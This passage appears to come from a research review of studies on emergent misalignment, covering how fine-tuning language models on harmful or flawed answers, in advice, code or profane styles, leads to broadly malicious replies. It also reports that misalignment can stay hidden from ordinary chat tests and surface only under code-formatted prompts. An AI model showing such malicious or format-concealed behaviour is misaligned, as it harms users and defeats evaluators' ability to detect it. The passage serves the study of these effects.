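*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful answers written by a model with flawed answers written by people. For the model-written answers, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. It then gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

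The human data consisted of insecure code from public repositories, poor answers to mathematics questions, and questions and answers that were broken or broke OpenAI's content rules. Wang and colleagues compared these with sound human code and answers. Broad misalignment appeared only under one of two conditions:

- The fine-tuned model had become somewhat incoherent. When Wang and colleagues considered only versions of GPT-4o with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1 per cent for every human dataset.
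- The original model was already slightly misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without training to refuse harmful requests had a misalignment score of 7 per cent at the start. Some human datasets raised the score to as much as three times that level, but the bad replies were mostly of the same few kinds as before.

Incoherence and misalignment rose together, within five to ten training steps. The flawed human data caused only slightly more misalignment than the sound data, and not consistently. Training on the human data also barely activated an internal feature that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", which is strongly active after training on GPT-4o's wrong answers. They conclude that the misalignment is probably a different effect, in which the model produces garbled replies, a few of which happen to read as malicious.

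Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make minimal rewrites of four of the human datasets. Many of the changes were hard to notice, but training on the rewrites caused less incoherence and less misalignment. GPT-4o was also the model being trained, so this was a light form of self-rewriting. They suggest that the damage came partly from training on off-policy text. But even a small edit can correct a mistake, so the rewrites may also have improved the content.

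The comparison between human and synthetic data has a similar problem. GPT-4o's wrong answers were in familiar wording and caused far more misalignment than the human ones. Ren and colleagues' familiarity hypothesis would predict this if models learn harmful content, like any other content, more easily from familiar text. Self-rewriting could then make a harmful dataset cause more misalignment. But GPT-4o's answers were also wrong on purpose, while most of the human errors were presumably accidental. If apparent intent matters, as Betley and colleagues suspect, that difference alone could explain the gap.

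### Advice as code and code as advice

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of harmful data while trying to keep the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code in which a function returned the advice, and did the same with a set of unpopular tastes in art and music. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, code formats produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment than advice formats.

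Not all of this reduction is due to format. In one published example, the insecure code contains a flaw that the assistant doesn't mention, whereas in the advice version the assistant also tells the user that the flaw is fine and that fixing it would be fussy. That is a new false claim, and it makes the assistant's bad intent easier to see.

The test is also more likely to detect harm from training on bad advice than from training on harmful code, because its questions are ordinary chat, which resembles requests for advice more than it resembles code. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing the original model's internal representation of each test question with the average for the training data. The trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across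 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model trained on harmful code might therefore look safe in chat but still behave badly when a question looks like code.

Dubiński and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the system prompt told it to answer in a Python template, 22.3 per cent were misaligned. The misalignment depended on the format, so a test with only ordinary questions would have missed it. Epifano did not test for such hidden misalignment, so the low rates after correction could be partly misleading.

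Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport, written as advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries. Misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. Training on harmful tutoring in one subject led to harmful tutoring in others, but had less effect on critiques. Turning advice into a summary changes the answer's purpose and usually some of its claims, not just its style, so the result doesn't show that wording matters.

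Framing can matter even without training. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), harmful answers in a prompt made some models broadly misaligned when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but had less effect when it presented them as evidence to consult.

### Swearing, and a model's own answers

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a small experiment that changed the style of harmless answers. The experimenter trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had reworded to include swearing. Two models checked that the reworded answers kept the facts and were not hostile to the reader. After training, Llama swore, was often rude and was less coherent. An automatic judge rated many of its harmless replies as misaligned, even when told to ignore the swearing. The experimenter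 read the 75 worst-rated replies and found only a small minority clearly malicious, but a model trained on the original answers had produced no clearly malicious replies.

Training on a style can therefore change more than a model's wording. A model may have learned in pretraining that people who swear at strangers also tend to be unkind in other ways, so that learning to swear makes it a little more unkind. Talking like a pirate, by contrast, hardly affected the LessWrong students' mathematics. The effect of a style probably depends on what else the model associates with it.

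A student project tested how training a model on its own answers affects its alignment and coherence. One copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6,000 ordinary prompts, and another on Llama's own answers to the same prompts. Training on its own answers made Llama more coherent and slightly more aligned. Training on the other models' answers made it clearly less coherent but hardly changed its alignment score. When the two sets were mixed, both scores rose roughly in line with the share of Llama's own answers. Coherence exceeded its original level only when more than half of the answers were Llama's.

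The study has serious limits. It used one very small model, eight passes through the data and GPT-4o as the only judge. The gain in alignment seemed to come mainly from the model following the prompt more closely. Llama wrote its answers without seeing the originals, so the two sets differed in content and difficulty as well as wording. Because none of the data was intentionally harmful, the experiment can't show whether a model's own wording protects it from harmful content.

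Askin and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They trained a student model on its own replies to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens. The student still became misaligned, more so than after ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers. Using the student's own wording did not prevent this, because the training signal came from the teacher's scores.

### Which effects follow content and which follow form

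Broad misalignment after training on deliberately harmful answers depends mostly on the answers' content. The best evidence is a comparison in which GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect answers to the same questions in nearly the same form, and only the incorrect ones caused the misalignment. Epifano's corrections also support this. However, "harmful" is a coarse description of content. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5 per cent of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while another selection of the same size led to only 20 per cent.

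When a model becomes incoherent after training on human text, the incoherence comes mostly from the text's form, since sound and flawed answers caused similar amounts of it and light rewording reduced it. The occasional malicious replies that accompany it seem to have the same cause. When the content of the training data causes misalignment, format also affects which prompts bring it out.

Other effects still cannot be attributed to style or content alone. Li and colleagues' 52.5 per cent reduction reflects a change of format, some change of content and a test that suits one format better. The loss of refusals after training on harmless answers, which rewriting with SDFT reduced, involved length and detail as well as phrasing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also warns that lost ability can be mistaken for changed behaviour when misalignment is measured by a single rate, and that models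 with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

Training settings can matter as much as content or form. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code appeared late in training, after the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its previous value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. Both runs used the same harmful answers, just as Joshi and colleagues' experiments on forgetting used the same unfamiliar answers.
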